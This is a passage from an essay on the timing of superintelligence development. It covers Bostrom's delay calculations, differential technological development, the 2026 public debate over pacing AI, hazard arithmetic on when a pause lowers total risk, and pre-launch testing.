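| 5% | none | none | 7 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | none | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting does harm in this model because 2.5% of people die each year, but those deaths don't threaten humanity's survival. Someone who wanted only to minimise existential risk would replace the 2.5% with the yearly existential risk from waiting. If that were 0.2% and superintelligence would eliminate it, the best delay in the 20% row, with the risk from superintelligence falling 10% a year, would be 22 years instead of 8 months. Bostrom left that analysis for later work.

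He also expects safety research to advance fastest just after a superintelligence-capable system exists, when researchers can study the system itself and use it to help them. In many of his scenarios, the best strategy is therefore what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving fast until such a system exists and then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment.

In *Full Speed Ahead*, Olle Häggström calls this kind of accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. On LessWrong, a critic of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that the calculation assumes away nearly every moral and practical problem, and that people will cite it as an argument for speed anyway. The reply was that the interests of people alive today are one part of a sensible moral view and worth analysing separately. That defence is fair, but a 97% risk is acceptable only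 if nothing matters besides those interests, including whether future generations exist.

### Speeding up the right things

Differential technological development means speeding up protective technology relative to dangerous technology, rather than changing the pace of all research. Suppose a dangerous technology is 10 years away, a defence against it is 15 years away, and each year with the danger but without the defence carries a 1% risk. The five-year gap then carries a total risk of about 5%. Doubling the speed of all research halves the gap and the risk. Bringing only the defence forward by five years removes the gap and the risk.

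This can work even if nobody slows science down. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) considers directing effort towards goals other than faster science, and argues that several years of such work could be quite valuable if transformative AI is close.

Many tools can both lower and raise risk. Software that finds security flaws helps people who want to repair them as well as people who want to exploit them. Techniques for controlling AI make it safer, but they also make it more useful, which attracts investment and speeds up its development.

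Even a purely protective tool may not lower the risk. Binder warns that spreading safety techniques won't always help, because selfish developers have reason to accept riskier gambles than humanity would. If a company launches as soon as it thinks the risk is below 5%, a technique that halves the risk may lead it to launch earlier, at the same 5% risk.

Equipment that cleans indoor air is much harder to turn into a weapon than a laboratory that can engineer viruses. Funders can favour technologies that are hard to misuse without having to classify every invention correctly.

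### The argument over pacing AI

In September 2026, AI companies and politicians argued publicly about how fast to develop AI. Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needs pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, noting that Meta had delayed a model on its own over safety concerns. President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, but at the start of October each company could still set its own pace.

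The delay rule seems to favour slowing down. Ord's estimates of the risk from pandemics, nuclear war and climate change come to roughly 3.5% over a century, or 0.035% a year. If the transition to superintelligence carries a 10% risk, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut that risk by more than about one three-hundredth. Current AI models add to the standing risk, but the standing risk would have to be many times higher to outweigh even modest progress on safety.

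Several recent economic models make the same comparison. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) takes its 75% chance of catastrophe from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It stresses that pausing AI capabilities doesn't stop safety research. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which uses similar equations, a year of safety research cuts all later danger to 36% of what it would have been. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) places three-quarters of the danger in the second half of AI's development.

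We can combine these figures to estimate when a pause would lower total risk. A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39, because 1 − e^(−1.39) is 0.75. Three-quarters of that hazard, or 1.04, lies in the second half. A year's pause at the halfway point would cut the second-half hazard to 0.37, a reduction of 0.67. The pause would therefore lower total risk as long as the paused year itself carried less than about a 49% chance of catastrophe. If a year of research reduced later danger by only 1%, the reduction would be 0.01, and the pause would raise total risk if the paused year carried more than about a 1% chance of catastrophe. The rate of safety progress in these models comes from fitting them to somebody's judgement of the risk, so we can't use them to determine which case we are in.

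The stronger objections to a pause are that it might not work or might make the transition more dangerous. Bostrom lists many ways either could happen. Development might move to secret or military projects. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance suddenly once it ended. An early pause might achieve little and leave people unwilling to accept a later one. Enforcement could also require powers that a government then keeps permanently.

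Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that giving each competing company more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but may raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on how it changes the companies' choice between speed and safety.

If rivals can agree to slow down together, none of them would be overtaken for pausing. In *Toby Ord on Where AGI Timelines Go Wrong*, Ord argues that an agreement between the United States and China is more plausible than people assume. If progress is gradual, governments will be able to see the danger in existing systems instead of having to imagine it. He also warns that if AI begins to improve itself rapidly, the first company to achieve this could gain a lead of many effective years, which would increase the pressure to race.

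Governments and companies could also tie the pace to evidence instead of choosing a date in advance. Bostrom models a developer that tests its system repeatedly and launches only when the results are good enough. In his model, a system's chance of failing each test equals its risk of causing a catastrophe. If the risks stayed the same, a system with a 10% risk would pass three tests in a row 73% of the time, one with a 20% risk about half the time, and one with an 80% risk less than 1% of the time. Tests like these can prevent the most dangerous launches, but passing them doesn't show that a system is safe, and they help only if the developer is willing to wait after a failure.
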